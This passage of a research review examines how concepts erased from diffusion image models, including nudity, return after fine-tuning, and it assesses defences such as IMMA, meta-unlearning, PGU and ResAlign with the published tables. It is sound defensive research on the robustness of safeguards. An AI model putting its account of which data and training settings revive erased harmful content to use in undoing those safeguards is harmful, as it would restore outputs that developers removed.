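They measured stability in two ways. The revival point is the number of concepts after which the target counts as back:

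$$k^* = \min\{k : \text{CLIP}_k \ge \text{CLIP}_{\text{orig}}-0.02 \ \text{ and } \ A_k \ge 0.3\}.$$

Here $\text{CLIP}_k$ is the average CLIP score on prompts for the target after $k$ concepts, $\text{CLIP}_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's score on the same prompts, and $A_k$ is the share of images in which a classifier finds the target. The other measure starts from a fresh copy of the erased model for each concept $c$, trains it on that concept alone and counts the epochs $e$ until the CLIP score recovers:

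$$e^*(c) = \min\{e : \text{CLIP}_e(c) \ge \text{CLIP}_{\text{orig}}-0.02\}.$$

They stopped at 91 epochs if the score hadn't reached the threshold by then.

The next table gives the classifier results from the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*. Two of the methods, Receler and SPM, add small trained modules to the network. A revival point of 0 means the paper counts the target as present before any fine-tuning.

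| Target | Method | Erased (%) | After 4 concepts (%) | After 7 (%) | After 10 (%) | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 | 4 |
| Golf ball | SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 | 3 |
| Golf ball | MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 | None |
| Golf ball | UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | None |
| Golf ball | Receler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Golf ball | SPM | 29 | 65 | 63 | 53 | 0 |
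| Golf ball | Concept ablation | 63 | 63 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | ESD-u | 8 | 29 | 43 | 44 | 5 |
| Van Gogh | SalUn | 15 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 1 |
| Van Gogh | EraseDiff | 13 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 1 |
| Van Gogh | Receler | 0 | 7 | 7 | 13 | None |
| Van Gogh | UCE | 31 | 53 | 51 | 53 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | SPM | 73 | 46 | 42 | 75 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | Concept ablation | 96 | 93 | 89 | 94 | 0 |

In the paper's table, the target concept was erased and then came back under fine-tuning in five of the fourteen models, although the abstract states without qualification that erased concepts revive. In four others the concept stayed out by the paper's own measure, and in the remaining five it had not been properly erased before fine-tuning. Each rate comes from 100 images, so its standard error near the 30% threshold is about 4.6 percentage points, which makes a revival point of 3 hard to tell from one of 4.

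The measure can also miss a large return of the concept, because it counts a revival only when both scores cross their thresholds. For models with nudity erased, the classifier rate rose from 16% to 70% under MACE and from 0% to 61% under Receler. *The Illusion of Unlearning* records no revival for either model because the CLIP score stayed too low. Based on revival points alone, these two models would look like the safest of the five tested on nudity.

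### How unrelated was the data?

George and colleagues write in their abstract that "general or unrelated prompts" are enough to revive a concept. Alam and colleagues, who built the SPQR benchmark, describe the same study as targeted fine-tuning by someone who knows what the developer erased. The list of concepts mostly supports the second description. GPT-4o chose the subjects for their closeness to golf balls, and four of the ten come from golf, though none of the images was meant to show a golf ball. Every entry on the Van Gogh list relates to painting.

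It would be good evidence for the abstract's claim if golf balls returned after training on piano keyboards, but not if they returned after training on golf clubs and driving ranges. The supplement gives two conflicting training orders. One runs in ascending order of similarity to the target, which would put piano keyboards near the start, and the other runs in ascending order of distance, which would put golf clubs near the start. Aladawi and colleagues, who reused the design, read it as closest first. On that reading, golf balls returned in the ESD-u model after four golf-related subjects, and most of the more distant subjects came after that. The single-concept test avoids this problem because it trains a separate copy of the model on each concept.

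The word "unrelated" also needs care in the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, because some of the training data resembles the erased concept. Fine-tuning on portraits of ten other celebrities after erasing one actor still trains the model to connect famous names with faces. In the Iron Man test, the training captions and the test prompts used the same five sentences, such as "A portrait of [name]", with only the name changed. Of the four tests, the object test uses the least related concepts, since a trout and an oak tree have little in common with a car or a ship.

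### Pokémon, Naruto and sneakers

Kim and colleagues used three image sets that share an anime drawing style but differ in how often people appear. People commonly use two of them, Pokémon and Naruto, to practise fine-tuning. For the third, Kim and colleagues chose pictures near the boundary between safe and unsafe from Danbooru, a website for anime art, and checked by hand that none showed exposed body parts.

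They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and SDD, fine-tuned the resulting models on each set, and then used NudeNet to count images with exposed body parts. They also fine-tuned the original model, without erasure, in the same way. In the table, "full" means they trained all the weights, and Modular LoRA is their proposed remedy.

| Model | Before (%) | Pokémon (%) | Naruto (%) | Danbooru (%) |
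|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Fine-tuning slightly lowered the undefended model's rate on every set, so the model wasn't learning nudity from the images, and the rise in the erased models must come from damage to the erasure. Recovery was greater when the data were closer to the target. For ESD with full training, normalised recovery was 0.14 after Pokémon, 0.28 after Naruto and 0.63 after Danbooru.

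Other targets also returned. For harmful content more generally, the share of images that Q16 flagged rose from 47% to an average of 65% under ESD with full training, compared with about 80% for the undefended model after the same fine-tuning. The Van Gogh concept returned at most partially. The average CLIP score on prompts that named his paintings rose from 0.173 to 0.224, compared with 0.313 for the original model.

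Kim and colleagues found a similar effect in FLUX.1, whose developers haven't published how they made it safe. When asked for pictures with an artist's signature, FLUX.1 included a signature in 3% of images. After 2,000 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, which contain no signatures, the rate was 25%. Nobody outside the company can say whether the developers suppressed signatures deliberately, so this isn't a test of a known erasure method.

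In the Stable Diffusion tests, unsafe images returned before the model learned the anime style. Kim and colleagues conclude that the weights first drift back toward their original values, and only then does the model learn the new material. Yuan and colleagues explain in much the same way why training on data without the erased concept reverses erasure.

To see what the fine-tuning had learned, Kim and colleagues wrote the final model as a sum:

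$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}} .$$

One LoRA performed the erasure, and a second LoRA was then fine-tuned only on Pokémon pictures. Subtracting the fine-tuning LoRA from the original model made it produce less nudity, so the fine-tuning LoRA seems to have learned the reverse of the erasure. In a DreamBooth test, a LoRA was fine-tuned on five photographs of sneakers and then added to the original model without the erasure. With this LoRA added, 62% of the model's images were harmful if the LoRA had been trained with the erasure attached, compared with 32% if it had been trained without it.

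Modular LoRA follows from this finding. The developer removes $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, trains a new LoRA on the original model, and restores $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ before generating images. Because the erasure is absent while the new LoRA trains, there is no erasure for it to undo. As the table shows, this kept the SDD rate below 2.5% on all three sets, though the ESD rate still rose from 4.5% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on Danbooru.

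The remedy suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights private. It offers little protection for a published model, because users would need the unprotected original to train on and could then leave the safety LoRA off. Kim and colleagues call it an intermediate solution.

### Why the rates differ

All of these studies tested some version of ESD, so it is the best method for comparing their results. The last two rows come from Aladawi and colleagues, who repeated the ten-concept design in 2026 and reported the highest rate reached during fine-tuning.

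| Study | Target | Harmless training data | ESD, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Three objects | 40 images of fish, plants and other things | 19 → 99 |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Iron Man | Other fictional characters | 0 → 10 |
| *The Illusion of Unlearning* | Golf ball | 500 images, golf clubs to piano keyboards | 0 → 54 |
| *The Illusion of Unlearning* | Van Gogh | 500 images of other painting styles | 8 → 44 |
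| Kim and colleagues | Nudity | Pokémon | 12 → 18 |
| Kim and colleagues | Nudity | Danbooru | 12 → 40 |
| Aladawi and colleagues | Golf ball | Ten related concepts, up to 500 images | 5 → 75 |
| Aladawi and colleagues | Van Gogh | Ten related styles, up to 500 images | 5 → 71 |

How closely the training images relate to the erased concept can't explain the differences between studies. The largest return followed training on some of the least related images, and one of the smallest followed training on images closely related to the target. Within Kim and colleagues' study, which used the same method and target throughout, more of the concept returned as the three datasets became more closely related to it. Relatedness probably matters, but other differences between the studies are large enough to hide its effect.

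One of these is how many concepts the developer erased. In the case that reached 99%, Suriyakumar and colleagues removed three objects at once, and they found that ESD gets less stable as the number grows. They also applied ESD mainly to the cross-attention layers, while *The Illusion of Unlearning* used ESD-u, which changes the other layers.

The training method also matters. When Kim and colleagues erased with full training and then fine-tuned on Pokémon with LoRA, the share of unsafe images barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.9%. When they used LoRA at both stages, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. Either result alone would be misleading about how safe LoRA is. Alam and colleagues, using strictly unrelated data, found that LoRA usually weakens initially robust methods less than full fine-tuning does.

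Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as a return. *The Illusion of Unlearning* records no revival for MACE when erased golf balls reappear in 15% of images. Suriyakumar and colleagues treat practically the same result, 16% for celebrities erased with MACE, as evidence of resurgence.

The 2026 repeat reproduced some findings but not others. Receler again suppressed both golf balls and Van Gogh, with peaks of 20% and 0%. Under ESD-u, Van Gogh returned at about the same stage as before, but golf balls returned within the first one or two fine-tuning concepts. UCE's results changed the most. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, it mapped golf balls to "outdoor activity" and removed them almost completely, but in the repeat it left them in 80% of images. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that UCE's settings and the format of the text embeddings caused the difference. If the same method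 can leave the same concept in either 1% or 80% of images before further fine-tuning, readers can learn little about the method by comparing later increases across papers.

UCE held up well with celebrities, but Van Gogh's style came back in the targeted test by Li and colleagues. The targets differ, but the contrast fits the idea that UCE cuts the link between a name and its picture. Fine-tuning on captioned pictures of the target would then repair that link, whereas pictures of other people would not.

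Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning copies of one erased model on different sets of images (golf clubs, piano keyboards and Pokémon), with the same number of images and training steps for each copy. George and colleagues' single-concept test is close to this design, but it uses only the CLIP score, which can rise even if the erased concept hasn't returned. Repeating the test with a concept detector, and with the undefended model for comparison, would show how much it matters whether the training images are related to the erased concept.

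## How do defended and undefended models differ as fine-tuning proceeds?

A recovery curve plots the score for the target concept, usually a detection rate, against the amount of fine-tuning. Unlike a single score taken after fine-tuning, it shows how fast the concept returns and where the score levels off. Since 2023, several teams have built defences meant to make erasure last, and their evidence is either recovery curves or a few points from them.

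For a defence added on top of erasure, the closest undefended model is the same erased model without the defence. Fine-tuning the original, unerased model in the same way is also useful, because it shows roughly how high the rate could go.

### Four ways to summarise a recovery curve

Let $r(t)$ be the detection rate after $t$ training steps, with $r_U$ for the undefended model and $r_D$ for the defended one.

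| Summary | Definition |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | $r(T)$ for a chosen number of steps $T$ |
| Training needed to reach a threshold | The smallest $t$ with $r(t)\ge\tau$ |
| Area between the curves, per step | $\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \bigl[r_U(t)-r_D(t)\bigr]\,dt$ |
| Final level | The rate at which the curve stops rising |

The next table gives invented golf-ball rates for three models under the same targeted fine-tuning. The undefended model has had golf balls erased, the defended model has had the same erasure plus a defence, and the never-learned model had no golf balls in its original training data.

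| Steps (invented data) | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (%) | 1 | 15 | 40 | 65 | 80 | 86 | 87 |
| Defended (%) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 40 | 79 | 86 |
| Never-learned (%) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 45 | 70 | 85 |

At 50 steps, the defended model draws golf balls in 8% of images, compared with 65% for the undefended model and 20% for the never-learned model, so it seems harder to teach than either. By 250 steps, it draws golf balls more often than the never-learned model, which suggests that some of the concept had survived erasure. By 500 steps, all three models are within two percentage points of each other, and a tester who looked only then would conclude that the defence does nothing.

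Choosing a threshold instead of a checkpoint doesn't avoid the problem. If we draw straight lines between the checkpoints, the undefended model reaches 30% after about 19 steps, the never-learned model after 70 and the defended model after 84. At a threshold of 60%, the figures are 45, 190 and 177, so the defended model gets there before the never-learned one. The gap between the defended and undefended curves averages about 41 points over the first 100 steps but 17 over all 500, because the curves nearly meet in the final stretch, which makes up half the steps.

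The main question is whether a defence delays recovery or lowers its final level. Suppose that at one checkpoint the undefended model scores 60% and the defended model 30%. The defence may have stretched the recovery curve over time, so that $r_D(t)=r_U(t/k)$ for some $k>1$, or scaled it down, so that $r_D(t)=0.5\,r_U(t)$. One checkpoint isn't enough to distinguish these cases. If the defence only stretches the curve, training $k$ times as long recovers the concept as fully as it would from the undefended model.

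Telling them apart requires training until the curve is flat, and sampling error makes it hard to judge when that has happened. With 200 independent images at each checkpoint, two rates near 85% must differ by about 7 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The defended model's rise from 79% to 86% in the example is right at that threshold.

### IMMA

Zheng and Yeh's IMMA (2023) is an early immunisation method. It imitates the attacker during the defence's own training. Let $\theta$ be the weights the developer will release, $\phi$ the weights the attacker trains (such as LoRA matrices), $c'$ the target concept and $L$ the attacker's training loss. IMMA solves a two-level problem:

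$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_2, c';\theta,\phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi} L(x_1,c';\theta,\phi).$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate samples of target images. The lower level finds the attacker's best result from a given starting point. The upper level then changes the starting point to make that result poor.

Solving the lower level fully at every round would take too long, so IMMA takes a single gradient step on $\phi$, changes $\theta$ to raise the loss, and carries $\phi$ over to the next round. It changes only the cross-attention layers. When Zheng and Yeh left out the lower level, which simulates the attacker, and only raised the loss, the model produced poor images after they fine-tuned it on a different, permitted concept.

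To test relearning, they erased eight art styles and ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. They then applied the same LoRA training, on 20 images of the target, to each erased model with and without IMMA. They don't report this training for the original, unerased model. The table gives ResNet-50 detection rates over 500 images for four of the objects and the average for all ten. "Other objects" are the nine that weren't the target.

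| Object | Erased (%) | After LoRA, no IMMA (%) | After LoRA, IMMA (%) | Other objects, no IMMA (%) | Other objects, IMMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 5.6 | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Golf ball | 0.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 36.7 |
| Parachute | 2.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| Average of ten | 1.3 | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

IMMA almost stopped the erased objects from returning, but it also lowered the rate for objects not meant to be erased by 21 points, a limitation that Zheng and Yeh acknowledge. General damage to the model can't explain most of the protection. The other objects kept about 70% of their former rate, and a proportional loss would have lowered the target's rate from 45.5% to about 32%, whereas with IMMA it was 2.2%.

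These rates come from an early point on the curve, after only three epochs, or 60 image presentations. To follow longer training, Zheng and Yeh compared generated images with reference images of the target at every epoch. Their similarity gap ratio (SGR) is

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{M(x_r,x_A)-M(x_r,x_I)}{M(x_r,x_A)},$$

where $x_r$ are the reference images, $x_A$ the images after fine-tuning without IMMA, $x_I$ those after fine-tuning with IMMA, and $M$ a measure of image similarity. They used three measures: one minus LPIPS (a learned estimate of how different two images look), similarity in CLIP's image space, and similarity in the feature space of DINO, an image network that learned without labels.

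| Erased concepts | SGR, LPIPS (%) | SGR, CLIP (%) | SGR, DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight styles | 23.8 | 5.9 | 24.1 |
| Ten objects | 23.5 | 11.4 | 41.6 |

These are averages of the published rows, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for some of them. The SGR is hard to interpret because it doesn't account for the similarity between unrelated images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that similarity to the reference golf balls is 0.80 without IMMA and 0.60 with it. The SGR is then 25%. But if unrelated images score 0.55, IMMA has removed 0.20 of the 0.25 above that baseline, or 80%. Unrelated images have fairly high CLIP similarity, which may be why the SGRs in the CLIP column are so low. The SGR also rises if the fine-tuned model's images are lower in quality, since a badly rendered golf ball resembles the references less.

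For styles, the gap between the curves with and without IMMA stayed steady over 20 epochs, which suggests that IMMA reduced recovery rather than only delaying it, at least within those 20 epochs. The result for nudity was weaker. Compared with the original model's images, NudeNet found about 60% fewer exposed body parts after LoRA training without IMMA, and about 80% fewer after the same training with IMMA.

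Protection also varied with the training method. In a separate experiment, Zheng and Yeh immunised the model against learning ten personal objects, such as a particular chair. The average SGR with DINO was 37% against textual inversion and 28% against DreamBooth with LoRA, but only 12% against ordinary DreamBooth. They tested the model against the same method they had immunised it against, so an unexpected attack doesn't explain the 12% figure.

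### Meta-unlearning

An erased model keeps many harmless concepts related to the target, such as "skin" when the target is nudity, and these make the target easier to relearn. As a defence, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, train the model so that fine-tuning it on the target also damages these related concepts.

Let $L_F$ be the model's loss on target images and $g_F$ the gradient of that loss. Let $g_R$ be the gradient of the loss on related harmless images. A simulated attacker takes one step of size $\tau$ along $-g_F$. To a first approximation, meta-unlearning then minimises

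$$-L_F+\tau\lVert g_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\, g_F^{\top}g_R,$$

in addition to the ordinary erasure loss, where $\zeta$ is a weight. Minimising $-L_F$ makes the model bad at the target now. Minimising $\lVert g_F\rVert^2$ flattens the slope, so each fine-tuning step achieves less and recovery takes longer. The last term produces the self-destruction. The attacker's step changes the harmless loss by about $-\tau g_F^{\top}g_R$, so if the product is $-2$ and the step size 0.1, the harmless loss rises by 0.2 while the target loss falls.

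The direct evidence for self-destruction is limited. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a UCE-based model on explicit images and generated images for the prompt "woman" over the first 12 steps. After one step, the image had no human features. Women reappeared as training continued, but the image quality was poor. The damage may be short-lived, and sample images don't show how common it is. After fine-tuning on harmless images, the model's ordinary images looked normal, as intended.

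The recovery curves are more informative. Gao and colleagues applied six forms of erasure to Stable Diffusion 1.4 (three versions of ESD, plus SDD, UCE and RECE), each with and without meta-unlearning. They fine-tuned all twelve models identically on each of three image sets: explicit images from several prompts, explicit images from a single prompt, and harmless images of things like dogs, desks and trees. The table averages the published nudity scores over the six forms of erasure. For the original model, it gives only the score before fine-tuning, which was 97.2%.

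| Fine-tuned on | Model | 0 steps (%) | 50 (%) | 100 (%) | 200 (%) | 300 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, several prompts | Erased | 6.6 | 27.3 | 39.7 | 41.7 | 39.6 |
| Explicit, several prompts | Meta-unlearned | 0.9 | 11.0 | 23.7 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| Explicit, one prompt | Erased | 6.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 47.2 |
| Explicit, one prompt | Meta-unlearned | 0.9 | 9.6 | 17.5 | 23.6 | 32.3 |
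| Harmless | Erased | 6.6 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| Harmless | Meta-unlearned | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

On the explicit set from several prompts, both curves are flat from 200 to 300 steps, with the meta-unlearned one about 11 points lower. Almost 6 of those points were there before fine-tuning, because meta-unlearning also made the initial erasure stronger. Normalised recovery, calculated from the average scores, corrects for this difference. At 50 steps, it is 0.23 for the erased models and 0.10 for the meta-unlearned ones. At 300 steps, it is 0.36 and 0.29. Meta-unlearning therefore mostly delays recovery and modestly lowers its final level.

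On the single-prompt set, both curves were still rising at 300 steps, so we don't know where they would have ended. On harmless images, meta-unlearning kept the rate near 5%, a third of the rate without it.

The averages also don't show how much the scores depend on the original erasure method. At 300 steps on either explicit set, RECE without meta-unlearning scored 22.5%, lower than the meta-unlearned version of every other method. At 50 steps on the set from several prompts, RECE without meta-unlearning scored 16.2%, well above the 2% to 8% of the three meta-unlearned ESD models. A tester would therefore recommend one of those ESD models after 50 steps but plain RECE after 300. The scores are all consistent with 142 images per model, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points at 22.5%. Some of the gaps at 300 steps are small enough to be chance, but SDD's 48.6% on the several-prompt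 set is too high to be explained that way.

Gao and colleagues also erased two cartoon characters (SpongeBob and Snoopy) and two painters' styles from a larger model, SDXL. After 100 steps of targeted fine-tuning, the erased models generated them again, but the meta-unlearned models didn't. The results for these tests are example pictures without detection rates, so they don't show how often the characters or styles returned.

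### Projected gradient unlearning

Projected gradient unlearning (PGU), which Aladawi and colleagues adapted to text-to-image models in April 2026, is a short extra training stage for a model that has already had a concept erased. Unlike IMMA and meta-unlearning, it doesn't simulate an attack.

The developer first picks "retain concepts" that look like the target. For golf balls, these include ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. The program runs prompts for them through the U-Net and records the inputs $r$ to each layer. It then finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in those inputs, for example 70% of it, and builds a matrix $P$ that projects onto them. During 100 further training steps, it replaces each gradient $G$ with

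$$G - GP .$$

The projected update doesn't change the layer's output for inputs that lie in the retained directions. In two dimensions, suppose the input for "ping-pong ball" lies along the retained direction $(1,0)$ and one row of the gradient is $(3,4)$. The projection leaves $(0,4)$, whose dot product with $(1,0)$ is zero, so the layer's response to a ping-pong ball stays the same.

Aladawi and colleagues say this guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the mathematics doesn't support that claim. The projection restricts only the developer's own 100 steps, while a user who downloads the model trains it with ordinary gradients and can move the weights in any direction. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether PGU makes erasure last. For models erased with ESD, the 100 steps also continue the ESD training, so some of the benefit could come from erasing for longer.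 Running the same 100 steps without the projection would separate these effects, but the published comparison of settings doesn't include such a run.

The PGU test used the ten-concept sequence from *The Illusion of Unlearning* and that paper's revival measure, which combines a CLIP threshold with a 30% classifier threshold. Erased models with and without PGU were fine-tuned on the same sequence, but no fine-tuning of the original model was reported.

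| Erasure and target | Before fine-tuning (%) | Revival, no PGU | Highest rate, no PGU (%) | Revival, PGU | Highest rate, PGU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | about 5 | C6 | 71.4 | None | 28.6 |
| ESD-u, golf ball | about 5 | C1 | 75.0 | C4 | 40.0 |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | about 5 | None | 19 | None | 14 |
| ESD-x, golf ball | about 5 | C4 | 55.0 | C4 | Not stated |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 11 | None | 24 | None | 14 |
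| UCE, golf ball | 80 | Erasure failed | 95 | Erasure failed | 95 |
| Receler, Van Gogh | 0 | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Receler, golf ball | about 5 | None | 20 | None | 25 |

Only three of the eight cases properly test PGU, and it helped in two of them, both with ESD-u. In four others, the concept stayed below the revival threshold without any defence. Van Gogh's style, for example, never revived under ESD-x. In the remaining case, UCE had failed to remove golf balls before fine-tuning began, so there was no erasure to protect.

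For Van Gogh, PGU lowered the highest rate from 71% to 29%. The rate stayed low through all ten checkpoints, so PGU reduced recovery within the tested budget. For golf balls, it both delayed the concept's return and lowered its peak. Aladawi and colleagues call the change from C1 to C4 a fourfold improvement, but this is a ratio of checkpoint numbers, not image counts. They write that the concept returned in the undefended model with only 50 images, while a figure caption runs from 50 images at C0 to 500 at C9, which would put C1 at 100 images and C4 at 250. By that count, the defended model needed 2.5 times as many images.

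The choice of retain concepts made a large difference. Golf balls revived at C2 when the retain concepts were tennis balls, footballs and basketballs instead of pearls and eggs. Under ESD-x, golf balls revived at C4 regardless of the retain concepts or settings. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ESD-x breaks only the link between word and picture, so fine-tuning only has to repair it. That fits these results, but it leaves open why ESD-x kept Van Gogh erased without any help.

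### ResAlign

Fine-tuning by an ordinary user can take many forms, and a defence that simulates one of them may fail against the rest. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, address this with ResAlign, which minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr].$$

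Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is lower when the model is worse at generating harmful images, $R$ keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original's, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after simulated fine-tuning. The term in brackets measures how much harmfulness fine-tuning restores. If $\beta=1$, the two copies of $L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$ cancel, and the objective no longer directly penalises harmfulness in the model before fine-tuning. Results were far worse at $\beta=1$ than at values from 0.3 to 0.9.

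To improve the released weights $\theta$, the developer needs to know how a change in $\theta$ would affect $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Tracing this through every training step would take too much memory. Li, Gu and colleagues instead treat fine-tuning as a search for weights that fit the new data without moving far from the start:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\tfrac12\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

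If a model had one weight and the fine-tuning loss had curvature $h$, moving the starting point by 1 would move the end point by $1/(1+h)$. When $h$ is large, the new data determine the end point and the starting point hardly matters. A real model has millions of weights, so ResAlign approximates the answer by repeating $x \leftarrow b-hx$ five times, where $b$ is the harmful-loss gradient after fine-tuning. For $b=1$ and $h=0.5$, starting from $x=0$, this gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, close to the exact value of $b/(1+h)=0.667$.

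In each round, ResAlign simulates several fine-tuning runs and averages the results. The runs differ in their data, learning rate, optimiser, loss and number of steps (5 to 30), and in whether they train all the weights or a LoRA. The whole process takes about an hour on one graphics card.

Li, Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned ResAlign and a range of erased models on two image sets they treat as harmless: DreamBench++, which has pictures of people and art styles, and DiffusionDB, which has images made from real users' prompts. They trained the full network for 200 steps and repeated this with three seeds. The table gives the share of images, generated from 931 prompts, in which NudeNet detected sexual content.

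| Model | Before (%) | After DreamBench++ (%) | After DiffusionDB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

SafeGen, which trains the self-attention layers to blur explicit images, lost nearly all its effect, as did AdvUnlearn after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned AdvUnlearn's text encoder along with the U-Net, so no frozen part protected the erasure, whereas one did in CeFlune's Van Gogh test. ResAlign had the lowest rates throughout, although its rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was about 50 times its starting rate.

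All the methods did worse on DiffusionDB, possibly because its images reflect whatever people typed into a public image generator, while the publisher of DreamBench++ certifies that its dataset contains nothing explicit.

In a separate experiment, Li, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model and ResAlign in the same way, with four personalisation methods. CustomDiffusion trains mainly the cross-attention layers, and SVDiff adjusts only the strength of existing patterns in each weight matrix. Neither was among the simulated attacks. The last two columns show how closely new images resembled the training images, as measured by DINO.

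| Method and data | Original, flagged (%) | ResAlign, flagged (%) | Original, likeness | ResAlign, likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, photographs of a dog | 36.5 | 0.2 | 0.876 | 0.861 |
| CustomDiffusion, paintings | 34.2 | 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.179 |
| LoRA, Pokémon | 32.7 | 0.3 | 0.455 | 0.433 |
| SVDiff, faces | 32.4 | 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.551 |

ResAlign learned the new subjects about as well as the original model did, so it didn't achieve its low rates by making all further training fail. But this comparison didn't include a plain erased model such as ESD, and the comparison on DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB didn't include a fine-tuned original model. Fine-tuning on a few photographs of a dog might have left ESD's erasure intact too, so the personalisation results can't show how much of the stability is due to ResAlign.

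The best evidence that the simulation helps comes from an ablation, in which most of the gain came from varying the simulated data. Without simulated fine-tuning, 22.7% of images contained sexual content after training on DreamBench++. Simulating one fixed kind of fine-tuning lowered this to 18.3%, varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9%. FID stayed near 18 in all four versions.

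Li, Gu and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. If fine-tuning shifts the $d$ weights by a small random amount of size $\sigma$, the expected rise in $L_{\text{harm}}$ is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\operatorname{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of $L_{\text{harm}}$ and the trace adds up the curvature in every direction. ResAlign would then work by finding a flat region where small shifts do little harm. Real fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, however, and a small trace can hide a steep rise in one direction behind a steep fall in another. They acknowledge the problem with the trace and present the analysis as a rough explanation.

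On harmless data, ResAlign's rate stayed low up to 500 steps while the other methods' rates rose quickly, so the defence reduced recovery over those steps. As the share of explicit images in the training set grew, every method got worse. At 20%, most erased models approached the original's rate, though ResAlign stayed below them. But when the training set was entirely explicit and the training also pushed the weights away from their starting point, ResAlign reached 24%, a normalised recovery of about 0.66. Li, Gu and colleagues report that the push made little difference. They doubt that any defence can fully withstand harmful data, since an attacker can always teach the concept as if it were new.

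ResAlign's default loss also tends to turn pictures for harmful prompts into distorted mosaics. With ESD's loss instead, the rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning, 8.2% after LoRA training on DreamBench++ and 11.8% after DiffusionDB. This rise is smaller than plain ESD's, but the ESD model had full fine-tuning, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

### The defences side by side

Two of these teams also tested rival defences. Li, Gu and colleagues ran IMMA and meta-unlearning through their harmless fine-tuning test. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the rate was 7.5% for IMMA, 11.3% for meta-unlearning and 1.9% for ResAlign. After DiffusionDB, the rates were 13.2%, 15.2% and 6.9%. They attribute the difference to ResAlign's varied simulations and more exact gradients. They say meta-unlearning ignores how the starting weights affect the simulated step, although Gao and colleagues describe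 calculating that effect.

Aladawi and colleagues compared PGU with meta-unlearning, each applied on top of ESD-u. Meta-unlearning did better on golf balls, where the concept did not revive and the rate peaked at 22.5%, against 40% for PGU. PGU did better on Van Gogh, at 28.6% against 35.2%. They conclude that PGU suits styles and meta-unlearning suits objects, but the evidence covers only one style and one object. The two Van Gogh results are also only a few points from the 30% cut-off, one below it and one above.

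The methods also take different amounts of time to run. Aladawi and colleagues report about six minutes for PGU and two hours for meta-unlearning. Li, Gu and colleagues measured twelve hours for meta-unlearning and one hour for ResAlign.

RECE has no built-in protection against fine-tuning, but in Li, Gu and colleagues' test it did about as well as IMMA and better than meta-unlearning. It also held up unusually well in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A new defence should therefore have to beat RECE and not just ESD, which is a much easier baseline.

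## Does a low score after fine-tuning mean the concept is gone?

A defended model that still scores low on the target concept after fine-tuning may have lost the concept. But it may also be too damaged to draw much of anything, or the tester may have fine-tuned it too weakly. The model may still draw the concept when a prompt asks for it without naming it, or contain traces of it that no test prompt brings out. Each explanation needs a separate check.

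### The model may be damaged

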